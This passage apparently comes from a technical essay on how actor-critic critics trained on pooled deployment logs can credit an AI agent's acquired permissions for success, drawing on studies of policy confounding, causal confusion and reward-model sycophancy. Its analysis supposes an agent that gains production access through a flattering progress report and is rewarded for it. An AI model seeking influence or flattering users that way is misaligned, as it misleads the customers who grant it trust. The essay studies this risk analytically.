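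Adding a second 80% signal with independent errors lowers the gain to 0.11 when the two signals agree. When they disagree, they cancel out and the gain returns to 0.36. So the critic's error would be largest where the rest of the record leaves competence most uncertain. The error should also tend to be larger at the start of a job than at the end, because the agent's work reveals more about its competence as the job goes on.

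The critic can also avoid the error without knowing competence if it can see everything customers relied on when setting permissions. Suppose customers grant wide permissions 90% of the time after two successes in a row by the same version, and 10% of the time otherwise. Two successes in a row are nine times as likely from the competent version as from the weak one. If the versions are equally common, a run that follows two successes has a 90% chance of coming from the competent version, whatever permissions the customer then grants. A critic that sees those two results predicts a success rate of 0.84 with either wide or narrow permissions, because the permissions give no further information about which version is running.

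Live customers rely on more than the log contains. They talk to colleagues, read the agent's code after the session ends, and hear about failures elsewhere in the company. Each of these can link permissions to competence through information that isn't in the critic's input.

A long record of results can reveal a good deal about competence. Zhang and colleagues built a value model that reads 256 of a checkpoint's past results before predicting how it will do on a new problem. On problems excluded from training, the model ranked pairs of checkpoints correctly 80% to 90% of the time, far better than the conventional critic. But these were mathematics problems with checkable answers, and few customers will give an agent 256 comparable jobs.

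Clues to competence may be weaker in live sessions than on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a language model mark each segment for 24 features, most of them signs of trouble such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. On benchmarks, the agent's core failures were associated with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower. In real use the differences were smaller and fewer were statistically significant, although a user's request to remove or revert work was still associated with a success rate 13 points lower. Outcome labels from real use are noisier, which would shrink the differences even if the features revealed competence equally well in both settings.

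These calculations also assume the best possible predictor, but a real network may rely on an easier clue. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robots that acted on the camera's viewpoint and ignored their instructions. They suggest this happens partly because neural networks learn simple patterns first. An agent's permissions may occupy one line of its state, while the evidence of its competence is scattered through a long history. A critic could rely on the permissions even when the history would make them redundant.

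### Policy confounding

So far, the hidden common cause has been something about the agent or its clients. A policy can also create spurious correlations through its own regular behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this policy confounding and set out the theory of it in *Bad Habits*.

Their definition concerns what a learned function keeps of the state. Let s be the full state, made up of many variables, and let Φ(s) be a representation that keeps only some of them. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

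R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side of each line covers only the states that the policy visits. The right side uses the do-operator to set the kept variables to the same values, and covers every state with those values, whether or not the policy would ever reach it. The first line compares rewards and the second compares what happens next. If the two sides of either line differ, the representation works in the states the policy usually visits but may fail in others.

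Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong goal and -0.1 for each step. The agent sees the signal only once, so at first it needs to remember it. Once it has learned to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can tell from its location which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

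To expose the habit, Suau and colleagues tested agents in a version of the grid with a patch of ice that pushes them from one path to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still find the right goal, while one that relies on location heads for the wrong one. The researchers also used two other grids. In Key2Door, the agent normally collects a key on its way to a door, but in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent always stays in the top row and so learns to ignore its row, but in the test a sign forces it down.

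They trained agents with PPO, which learns from experience collected by the current policy, and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from a replay buffer of past experience. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In all three grids, PPO's score in the altered test environment rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN still performed optimally in both versions long after it had settled on the best policy.

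DQN's test performance depended on the size of its buffer. With room for 100,000 experiences, the buffer kept data from many earlier policies. With room for only the latest 10,000, DQN's test performance in the Frozen T-Maze also declined, because recent policies with the same habits had filled the buffer. DQN avoided this decline with the small buffer if it kept acting randomly 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones maintained its test performance in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

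To check the mechanism as well as the scores, the researchers fed the trained PPO policy the same history with the colour of the signal switched and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal affected its choice near the end of the maze, but by 100,000 steps it did so only at the start.

An agent's requests for access could play the same role as location in the maze. Suppose a single version usually asks for production access after it has found the cause of a fault, and rarely before. Jobs with access will then succeed more often even if access doesn't help, because the agent had usually found the cause already. A critic that can't tell whether the agent has found the cause may credit the access for the success. The fixed-policy objection would not apply here either, though no one appears to have tested this.

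Suau and colleagues present their grids as teaching examples and leave open how far the problem extends to realistic settings. Later evidence comes from somewhat larger environments and mostly concerns related effects. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. MuZero plans with a learned model of its environment. At every stage of training, the learned model predicted value best for the policy from that same stage. Early models were badly wrong about later policies in the control tasks, but the effect was less evident in Breakout.

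Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) tested the remedy more directly in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They made agents wander for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode and then learn to solve the task from wherever they ended up. This improved performance on unseen layouts of a four-room grid, and they also report gains in the first-person game environment ViZDoom and in simulated control tasks. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) found that training on advantages instead of raw action values reduced policy confounding in three small grids. None of these tests involved language-model agents or influence that persists from one job to the next.

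### Diversity of behaviour and differences in competence

Suau and colleagues recommend data from a mixture of policies, but in the worked example that mixture causes the confounding. Mixing policies weakens the correlations that a single policy's behavior creates. If the policies also differ in competence, and people trust the better ones more, mixing them introduces a new correlation. This explanation is an inference, since no published experiment appears to examine both effects together.

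DQN's large buffer could help in the mazes because the remembered signal and the path taken were enough to determine the outcome, so nothing important about the old policies was hidden. DQN's usual training target also combines the recorded reward for a step with the network's current estimate of the best next action, so an old policy's later mistakes don't lower the target for the earlier step. By contrast, a critic trained on complete returns from an old version of a coding agent learns values that include the effects of all that version's later mistakes.

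An invented example shows the two effects together. Version A finds the cause of the fault in half its jobs. Jobs succeed 90% of the time when it has found the cause and 30% when it hasn't, regardless of access. It obtains production access in 80% of the jobs where it has found the cause and 20% of the others. A critic whose only input is access predicts a success probability 0.36 higher with access than without. This difference arises entirely because the version obtains access more often when it has found the cause.

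Suppose the data also include an equal number of jobs from version B, whose access in a given job is unrelated to whether it has found the cause. If B is as good as A at finding causes and has access in half its jobs, the predicted gain falls to 0.18, half the previous error. But if B finds the cause in only a tenth of its jobs, and customers therefore give it access in only a tenth, the predicted gain is 0.33. Most of the benefit of adding B's jobs is lost because low access is now evidence that the weaker version is doing the job.

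Weltevrede and colleagues describe the closest published trade-off. When they added random moves to a DQN agent's buffer, its performance on unseen layouts improved slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate. They argue that wider experience breaks old spurious correlations while inaccurate training targets introduce new ones. Their targets come from bootstrapping, which replaces the reward received after a later state with the learned value of that state. The targets are inaccurate where that learned value is poor. Old returns from a weaker agent, by contrast, accurately record the results of the wrong policy.

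The robot study by Xing and colleagues is closer to the problem of pooling. They show mathematically that two factors can be independent within each of several datasets but correlated when the datasets are pooled, because each factor helps to identify the dataset. In a simulated test, they raised the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and the robot policy's success on new combinations fell to zero. With a real robot, adding a third object that appeared from both viewpoints raised success on new combinations from 20% to 75%, and the robot stopped using the viewpoint as a shortcut.

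These robots learned by imitation, so their datasets differed in scenes and tasks but not in competence. The parallel for a critic would be data in which the same version works with both wide and narrow permissions. The mix of versions has to be the same at each level of influence. Some overlap is not enough, since both versions in the worked example already have runs at both levels.

A single version could add variety by acting at random, without adding weaker versions to the data, but customers will not accept 20% random actions on a production server. Ordinary releases are a milder source of variety. When a new version replaces an old one for every customer at once, it inherits the permissions its predecessor earned. For a while, the new version has the same overall competence everywhere but many levels of influence across customers, and its own record explains none of the difference.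 The permissions may still reflect which clients the agent serves well, because a new version is likely to share many of its predecessor's strengths.

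## What causal confusion in imitation and reward learning shows

The nearest evidence on what a critic might learn about permissions comes from models that copy an expert's actions (imitators) and models that predict which behaviour people would score more highly (reward models). Both can come to rely on features that accompany the right answer in their data without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion. In many experiments on this problem, the researchers knew the true causes, so they could check whether a model that predicted well relied on them.

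### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe two identical neural networks that learn to drive from recorded images, each labelled with what a human driver did at that moment. The first network's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's images have the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and on the road the light stays off until the network brakes.

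The dashboard light predicts braking because both depend on what the driver saw and did a moment earlier. Held-out recordings of the same driver can't reveal the mistake, because the correlation holds in them too. The correlation fails only when the network starts choosing the actions.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. They trained some imitators with the expert's previous action included in the input and others without it. In the games, they included it by printing a symbol on the screen. All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

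De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators in a realistic driving simulator. An imitator that could see the car's recent path fitted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, which the original experiment did not test for.

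Recorded demonstrations alone could not fix the problem. A standard algorithm for finding causes in passive data checks whether a variable still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, every variable, including the two real causes, failed this check because the past almost completely determined the present state.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any hypothesis about which inputs mattered. Then they ran the network under different hypotheses, recorded the total reward from each run, and used regression to work out which inputs to keep. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. As an alternative, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagreed, which helped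 in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

### Learned rewards that predict well and train badly

An imitator has no reward to learn from. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for the same mistake in a model whose whole job is to predict reward. In this method, someone compares pairs of trajectories (records of complete attempts at a task), and a network learns a reward function that agrees with the comparisons. The usual formula for the probability that trajectory B beats trajectory A is

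P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the learned reward added up over the whole trajectory. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise r.

The main experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To collect attempts of varying quality, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on each task's true reward and then made it act at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps. Their largest dataset contained 52,326 comparisons between pairs of 324 such trajectories, with the trajectory that earned more true reward labelled the winner. The data therefore mixed high and low skill, as the coding company's logs do.

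| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The error was in the learned reward, not in the reinforcement learning step, which found a policy that the learned reward rated highly. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the failed policy a score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

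The researchers traced the errors by measuring how the learned reward responded to each input. In the Reacher data, faster arm rotation correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave rotation speed a small positive weight. The policy then folded the arm and spun it far faster than anything in the training data, so even this small weight produced a large predicted reward. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every trajectory, so the signed difference between their positions almost always matched the distance between them. The network relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In Itch Scratching, the network put too much weight on the movements of two arm joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

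Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward helped a lot in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, because the spoon's position does matter and the network was misusing it. Permissions could cause either problem, since they might be irrelevant to a job or useful but overvalued.

More data helped in some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.60 with 52,326, while success in Itch Scratching stayed close to zero. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the learned reward misranked the policies when trained on the smallest dataset but not when trained on the largest. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available in the network's input. Causal confusion is therefore not inevitable, and it seems to be less of a problem when the real cause is simple and visible.

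Held-out accuracy predicted these differences poorly. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the comparisons, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

### Mixed skill and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the problem of a critic that can't observe competence. In the Feeding task, they hid all information about the food from the reward model. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the missing information had damaged the learned reward, not the robot's ability to do the task. The reward model had put more weight on its remaining inputs, including a joint angle irrelevant to the true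 reward. A critic that can't observe competence might similarly put more weight on permissions.

In an appendix to the study, Tien and colleagues compared reward learning from a policy's training checkpoints with reward learning from their noisy expert. This is the closest published parallel to a log pooled over several versions of an agent, since the checkpoints also differ in skill. The noisy expert's data led to similar or better performance, which suggests that the failures were not caused by adding random actions. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only Reacher and reports how well the trajectories scored, not which features the learned reward relied on.

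Policy skill was also not a hidden common cause in the Reacher data, unlike competence in the coding company's logs. The true reward in Reacher depends only on how far the tip is from the target and how hard the motors work, and both were inputs to the reward model. Once those two are known, the policy's skill gives no further information about the reward. The experiment without food does hide a cause of reward, but that cause is the state of the food, not the robot's skill. Nobody seems to have pooled policies of different skill, hidden the skill, and given the better policies some visible but useless privilege.

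Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a set of small grid tasks to produce such mistakes. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. The recorded agents often walk straight to the goal and stop there, so still water correlates with success. This resembles policy confounding, because still water predicts success only while agents keep to that habit. In others, the goal is usually in the same place during training, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

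The results depended heavily on chance. Chen and colleagues ran each method five times, and the averages differed because some methods learned the cue instead of the goal in more of those runs. On a task with lava to avoid, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Their method, which chooses the most informative trajectories to ask about and sorts them into a full ranking, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. Its advantage was statistically weak on some other tasks, and every method did badly on a task where the agent had to find the right door. Two existing methods that also choose their own questions were often no better than ordinary preference learning.

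### Cues in language-model reward models

The robot and grid studies used small networks and are old by current standards. Reward models for language are far larger and learn from much more varied comparisons. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that they still rely on superficial cues, though the cues and the direction of their effect have changed.

Length is the best-documented cue. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded, and was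 no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was padded.

The same models penalised expressions of doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Formatting also affects scores, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a list of cues that includes the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type.

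A correlation alone doesn't show that such a cue is spurious, because people may want lists or longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing little else. They then compared reward models' choices with those of human judges on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the correlation between feature and choice was +0.36 for one strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

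Reward models and human judges both strongly favoured answers laid out as lists, and disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. But they disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. This is a slight preference, like the weak link between speed and reward in the Reacher data, yet the reward models relied on jargon much more than people did. The critic in the coding company's case could go wrong without exaggerating a weak link, because permissions and success are already strongly linked in its logs.

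Agreement with the user is the cue most closely related to acquired influence, because people may well trust an agent more when it agrees with them. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a user's comment suggesting a wrong answer. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Explicit instructions against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) may not remove this tendency. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of another model, Gemma, which was following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward for sycophancy was still positive.

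Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimisation does with such a tilt. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by an average of Δ. If training pushes only weakly towards high reward, with strength β, their result implies that

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

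The sign of Δ therefore determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a policy that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so a rare behaviour grows slowly at first. Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

The researchers tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer or disputes a right one. Public reward models scored agreement with the user higher than disagreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest.

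Shapira and colleagues don't regard this tilt as a failure of reward modelling, because if annotators favour agreement, a reward model that predicts their choices correctly will favour it too. Agreement is then a real cause of reward, and the fault is in the reward itself. They also conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. In deployment, the customer who set the job often also decides whether to keep the work. If the conjecture holds, some of the value a critic gives to agreeable behaviour in deployment would reflect a real effect on reward.

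### What a good test score leaves open

Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, has the same weakness here as in the robot tasks. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks contain outputs from other sources, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces.

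In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that test data can fail to show whether an attempt to remove a bias will work. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, which differ only in the policy at the start of training. In the first case the correction works. In the second it works but shifts some of the optimisation onto a different cue. In the third it shifts the problem without any benefit, and in the fourth it overcorrects and does harm. Any score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true reward, but measuring what the trained policies do can tell the cases apart.

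They also produced the problem in practice. Penalising length while training a small language model cut its average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while its stated confidence rose. Some proposed reward models, such as the one in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), are designed to separate causal from non-causal features during training. A good score on held-out comparisons would not be enough to show that the separation had worked.

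### How far the analogy with a critic goes

A critic that accurately predicts next month's outcomes may still be wrong about how permissions affect them, just as a reward model with 97% accuracy was wrong about the spoon.

When competence is hidden, training favours causal errors more strongly than in Tien and colleagues' main experiments. In those experiments, the true reward function would have agreed with every comparison, so a network that found it would have lost no accuracy. In the worked example where influence has no effect, a critic that correctly ignored influence would have an average squared error of 0.24, compared with about 0.21 for the confounded critic. Fitting the data therefore favours the confounded critic, and so does choosing between critics by their accuracy on held-out logs.

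The analogy is much weaker on whether later training can correct the error. An imitator receives no reward, so its training data contains no evidence that waiting for the brake light was a mistake. A fixed reward model is itself the objective, so a policy trained on it scores higher by exploiting its errors, as the spinning arm did. In actor-critic training, the objective is still the reward from real outcomes, and developers keep refitting the critic to it. If an agent gains wider permissions and its jobs go no better, the critic will next be refitted on logs that include those jobs.

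The size of the error also differs. The Reacher policy could keep raising its score by spinning faster, beyond the range of the training data. Permissions often have only a few levels, and the logs contain jobs at each, so the critic's error in the worked example stays at 0.36. A computing budget has no such limit, so a critic that had learned to predict more reward for larger budgets might predict even more for budgets larger than any in its logs.

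The evidence is mixed on whether fresh data remove causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues also tested generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitator acts in the environment and a second network learns to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. In the Hopper task, letting the imitator see the previous action made no significant difference, although the method needed about 1,500 runs. The imitator learned from the consequences of its own actions, as a policy trained on deployment outcomes does.

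Tien and colleagues had less success with fresh comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, used the true reward to compare them with each other and with the old ones, and then updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Keeping the old comparisons in the training set and making each update brief may have limited the effect of the new data. The policy was also trained only on the learned reward, whereas a policy trained with a critic also receives real reward. Even so, 50 rounds of correctly labelled data from the failing policy did not fix the reward model.

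## How a critic's error reaches the policy update

In actor-critic training, the critic only helps to turn real reward into advantages, so how much of its error reaches the policy update depends on how the developers calculate the advantage. At one common setting, the error has no effect on the update on average.

### From predictions to advantages

The calculation starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the change in the critic's forecast over one step, plus any reward received on the way:

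δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, r_t is the reward that follows that step's action, V is the critic's prediction, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. Developers of language models commonly set γ to 1. Suppose the critic from the worked example predicts 0.42 while the coding agent has narrow permissions. The agent asks for production access, the customer grants it, and the prediction rises to 0.78. The temporal-difference error for that step is 0.36, although the agent has received no reward yet.

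Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into the estimate that PPO normally uses. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the temporal-difference errors from the present step onward, and each step's weight is γλ times the weight before it:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

If λ (lambda) is 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction over one step. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward received minus the critic's prediction at the start. Values in between mix the two.

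Developers set λ below 1 to reduce noise. The total reward depends on everything that happened after an action, much of it unrelated to that action, while the critic's forecast one step later is affected by fewer chance events. But a lower λ introduces bias if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise, because more data will average out noise, but a biased algorithm can still settle on a poor solution.

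### Separating out the error

No published source appears to have worked out what follows for acquired influence, but it takes only the definitions above. Write the critic as the true value for the policy now in training plus an error:

V(s) = V^π(s) + e(s)

Each temporal-difference error then contains an extra γe(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t). In the weighted sum, the error of any later state appears twice. It has a plus sign and weight γ(γλ)^(k−1) where the state ends one step, and a minus sign and weight (γλ)^k where it begins the next. Subtracting one weight from the other gives the total error in the advantage:

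−e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ) Σ (γλ)^(k−1) e(s_{t+k}), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Once the outcome has arrived, nothing remains to predict, so the errors are zero from there on and the sum stops.

The term −e(s_t) is an error in the baseline, the prediction that the estimate subtracts. It is the same whichever action the agent takes. The policy update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, and that gradient averages to zero over the policy's own choices because the probabilities must always sum to 1. An equal bonus for every action therefore changes nothing in expectation, though it adds noise to any single batch. (PPO limits how far each update can go, which makes the cancellation approximate after the first step on a batch.)

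The sum over later states is the bootstrapped error. It cancels only if every available action leads to states with the same error. Suppose the competent version of the coding agent is in training, with a true success rate of 0.90 regardless of its permissions. The critic's error is −0.48 with narrow permissions and −0.12 with wide ones. For the weak version, with a true rate of 0.30, the errors are +0.12 and +0.48. In both cases the error is 0.36 higher with wide permissions, and this difference gives an influence-gaining action its spurious credit. Whether the critic overestimates or underestimates overall has no effect on the average update.

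An appendix to *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar derivation for an estimate that uses K observed rewards and then the critic. Its expected bias is approximately γ^K e(s_{t+K}) − e(s_t). According to the appendix, the bias will be small if errors at different steps are not systematically correlated and γ^K is small. Neither condition holds here, because γ is 1, so γ^K stays at 1, and an error attached to permissions recurs at every step while the permissions last.

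Schulman and colleagues showed that an inaccurate critic biases the advantage estimate whenever λ is below 1. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with a value model resists reward hacking and tolerates an imperfect model, because value estimates serve as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation. This is right about error in the baseline, but it applies to the whole estimate only when λ is 1. The paper's experiments also suggest that inaccuracy will persist. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed policy's success at mathematics, and the larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones.

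Critic errors can also be systematic, as an influence error would be. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared an ordinary critic's predictions with the average result of 256 continuations from the same point. The predictions were too high where failure was likely and too low where success was likely. The critic in the worked example errs in the same directions because it gives the weak and competent versions the same forecast.

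### Fifty steps from permission to outcome

Suppose an action immediately wins wide permissions, which last through the next 50 states until the outcome arrives. With γ at 1, each of those states carries the extra 0.36, and their weights add up to 1 − λ^50. For influence that lasts K steps,

spurious credit = 0.36 × (1 − λ^K)

With K at 50, the credit is about 0.33 at λ = 0.95, 0.14 at 0.99 and zero at 1.

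The temporal-difference error credits the action that won the permissions with 0.36 as soon as the forecast jumps. The correction comes 50 steps later, when the last temporal-difference error is 0.36 lower than it would have been with narrow permissions. The weight of that last error in the earlier action's advantage is λ^50, which is only about 0.08 at λ = 0.95. Most of the correction falls on actions taken near the end of the job, where it does nothing to discourage influence. Permissions are already wide by then whatever the agent does next, so the correction is the same for every action and cancels out.

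At λ = 1 the correction is complete, so the update compares the actual outcomes of different actions that the policy sampled from the same state. This is close to an experiment on those actions. A confounded critic can't bias the comparison, because it only supplies the baseline.

Training makes an influence-gaining action more likely if the action reduces expected reward by less than the spurious credit it receives. Suppose the agent stops work to write a flattering progress report, which wins production access but cuts the job's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.70. The report's net credit, compared with carrying on, is about +0.13 at λ = 0.95, −0.06 at 0.99 and −0.20 at 1. Whether training reinforces or discourages the report therefore depends on λ, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

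If wide permissions actually raise the chance of success by 0.10, the action that obtains them receives that 0.10 in credit at every setting of λ, plus any spurious credit that remains at that setting. Setting λ to 1 will therefore not stop a policy from learning to gain influence that does raise reward.

These thresholds assume that the critic can recognise the action's cost. If it can't, and predicts as much success after the flattering report as after any other route to wide permissions, the cost enters only through the final outcome and so has a weight of λ^K. An action with cost c is then reinforced if

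c × λ^K < 0.36 × (1 − λ^K)

At λ = 0.99 and K = 50, the break-even cost rises from 0.14 to about 0.24. At λ = 0.95 it would be more than 4. Success is worth only 1, so until the critic changed, training would favour the action even if it guaranteed failure.

How fast the behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy. A policy that almost never seeks permissions will be slow to start seeking them more often.

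### What counts as a step

The value of λ is hard to interpret unless we know how long a step is. Fifty steps might cover a coding agent's whole job if each step is a turn, but only a couple of sentences if each step is a token. The table lists the spurious credit for longer-lasting influence.

| λ | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
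| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each token counts as a step, a λ of 0.99 removes almost none of the error from a job of ordinary length.

A delay between the action and the influence reduces the credit. If the permissions arrive m steps after the action, the credit is 0.36 × (λ^(m−1) − λ^K). At λ = 0.95, the first words of a hundred-token request for access would get almost no credit from the eventual jump in the forecast. But if similar requests often led to wide permissions in the logs, the critic's forecast could start rising while the agent was still writing, and the earlier tokens would then get some of the credit.

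For agents, Hou and colleagues calculate the temporal-difference error from the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, skipping the text that the environment returns in between. A customer's message granting access would be in the skipped text, so the whole jump would be assigned to the last token of the agent's request. They skip this text so that words the model didn't write don't add noise to the advantages.

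Acquired influence also lasts into later jobs, but this affects the update only if an episode spans several jobs. If each episode ends with one job's outcome, permissions granted afterwards produce no spurious credit, because the sum contains no later states. A developer might instead treat a customer's successive jobs as one long episode, so that the agent learns from the long-term effects of its work. Suppose the permissions last through ten jobs of 50 steps each, and the critic predicts 0.36 more reward from each job. The spurious credit at λ = 0.99 is then about 3.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful job. The agent could fail the first job and still have the influence-gaining action reinforced, as long as it kept the permissions.

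### A solved case with a hidden cause

The closest published analysis concerns a small control problem rather than trust or permissions. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) worked out exactly how an actor-critic learner behaves in this problem. The controller observes and adjusts one quantity while a second, hidden quantity keeps disturbing the first. The policy is a single number that sets how strongly the controller pushes back.

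The critic can't attribute persistent fluctuations to the hidden quantity, so it predicts that cost rises much too steeply as the visible quantity moves from its target. At the best policy available, the curvature of its predictions is 16.7, while the true curvature is 1.11. This error pushes the policy past the best strength, which is 1.65. The average update doesn't reach zero until the strength is 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best policy.

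The excess cost hardly changes for λ up to 0.95, and nearly all of it disappears between 0.98 and 0.99. Gözel then ran PPO with neural networks on the same problem, for ten million steps and with five random seeds per setting. The median cost was 0.318 at λ = 0.9 and 0.234 at 0.99, compared with 0.220 for the best policy that uses only the current observation. Giving the networks the last 32 observations, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden quantity, made no difference at either setting. A critic may therefore fail to learn an agent's competence even when its input contains the evidence.

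Gözel also found that no single λ is safe. At λ = 0.97, the excess cost was 29.6% when the hidden quantity changed slowly and 3.9% when it changed twice as fast. The safe value of λ depends on how long the hidden influence persists, much as the spurious credit for permissions depends on λ^K.

The analogy applies to the policy update but not to the critic. Gözel's critic learned partly from its own predictions, so raising λ improved both. A critic trained on pooled deployment logs would still predict 0.78 and 0.42 even if it learned only from complete returns, because those are the average returns in the logs. A higher λ would therefore keep the error out of the update without correcting the critic.

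### Settings in current use

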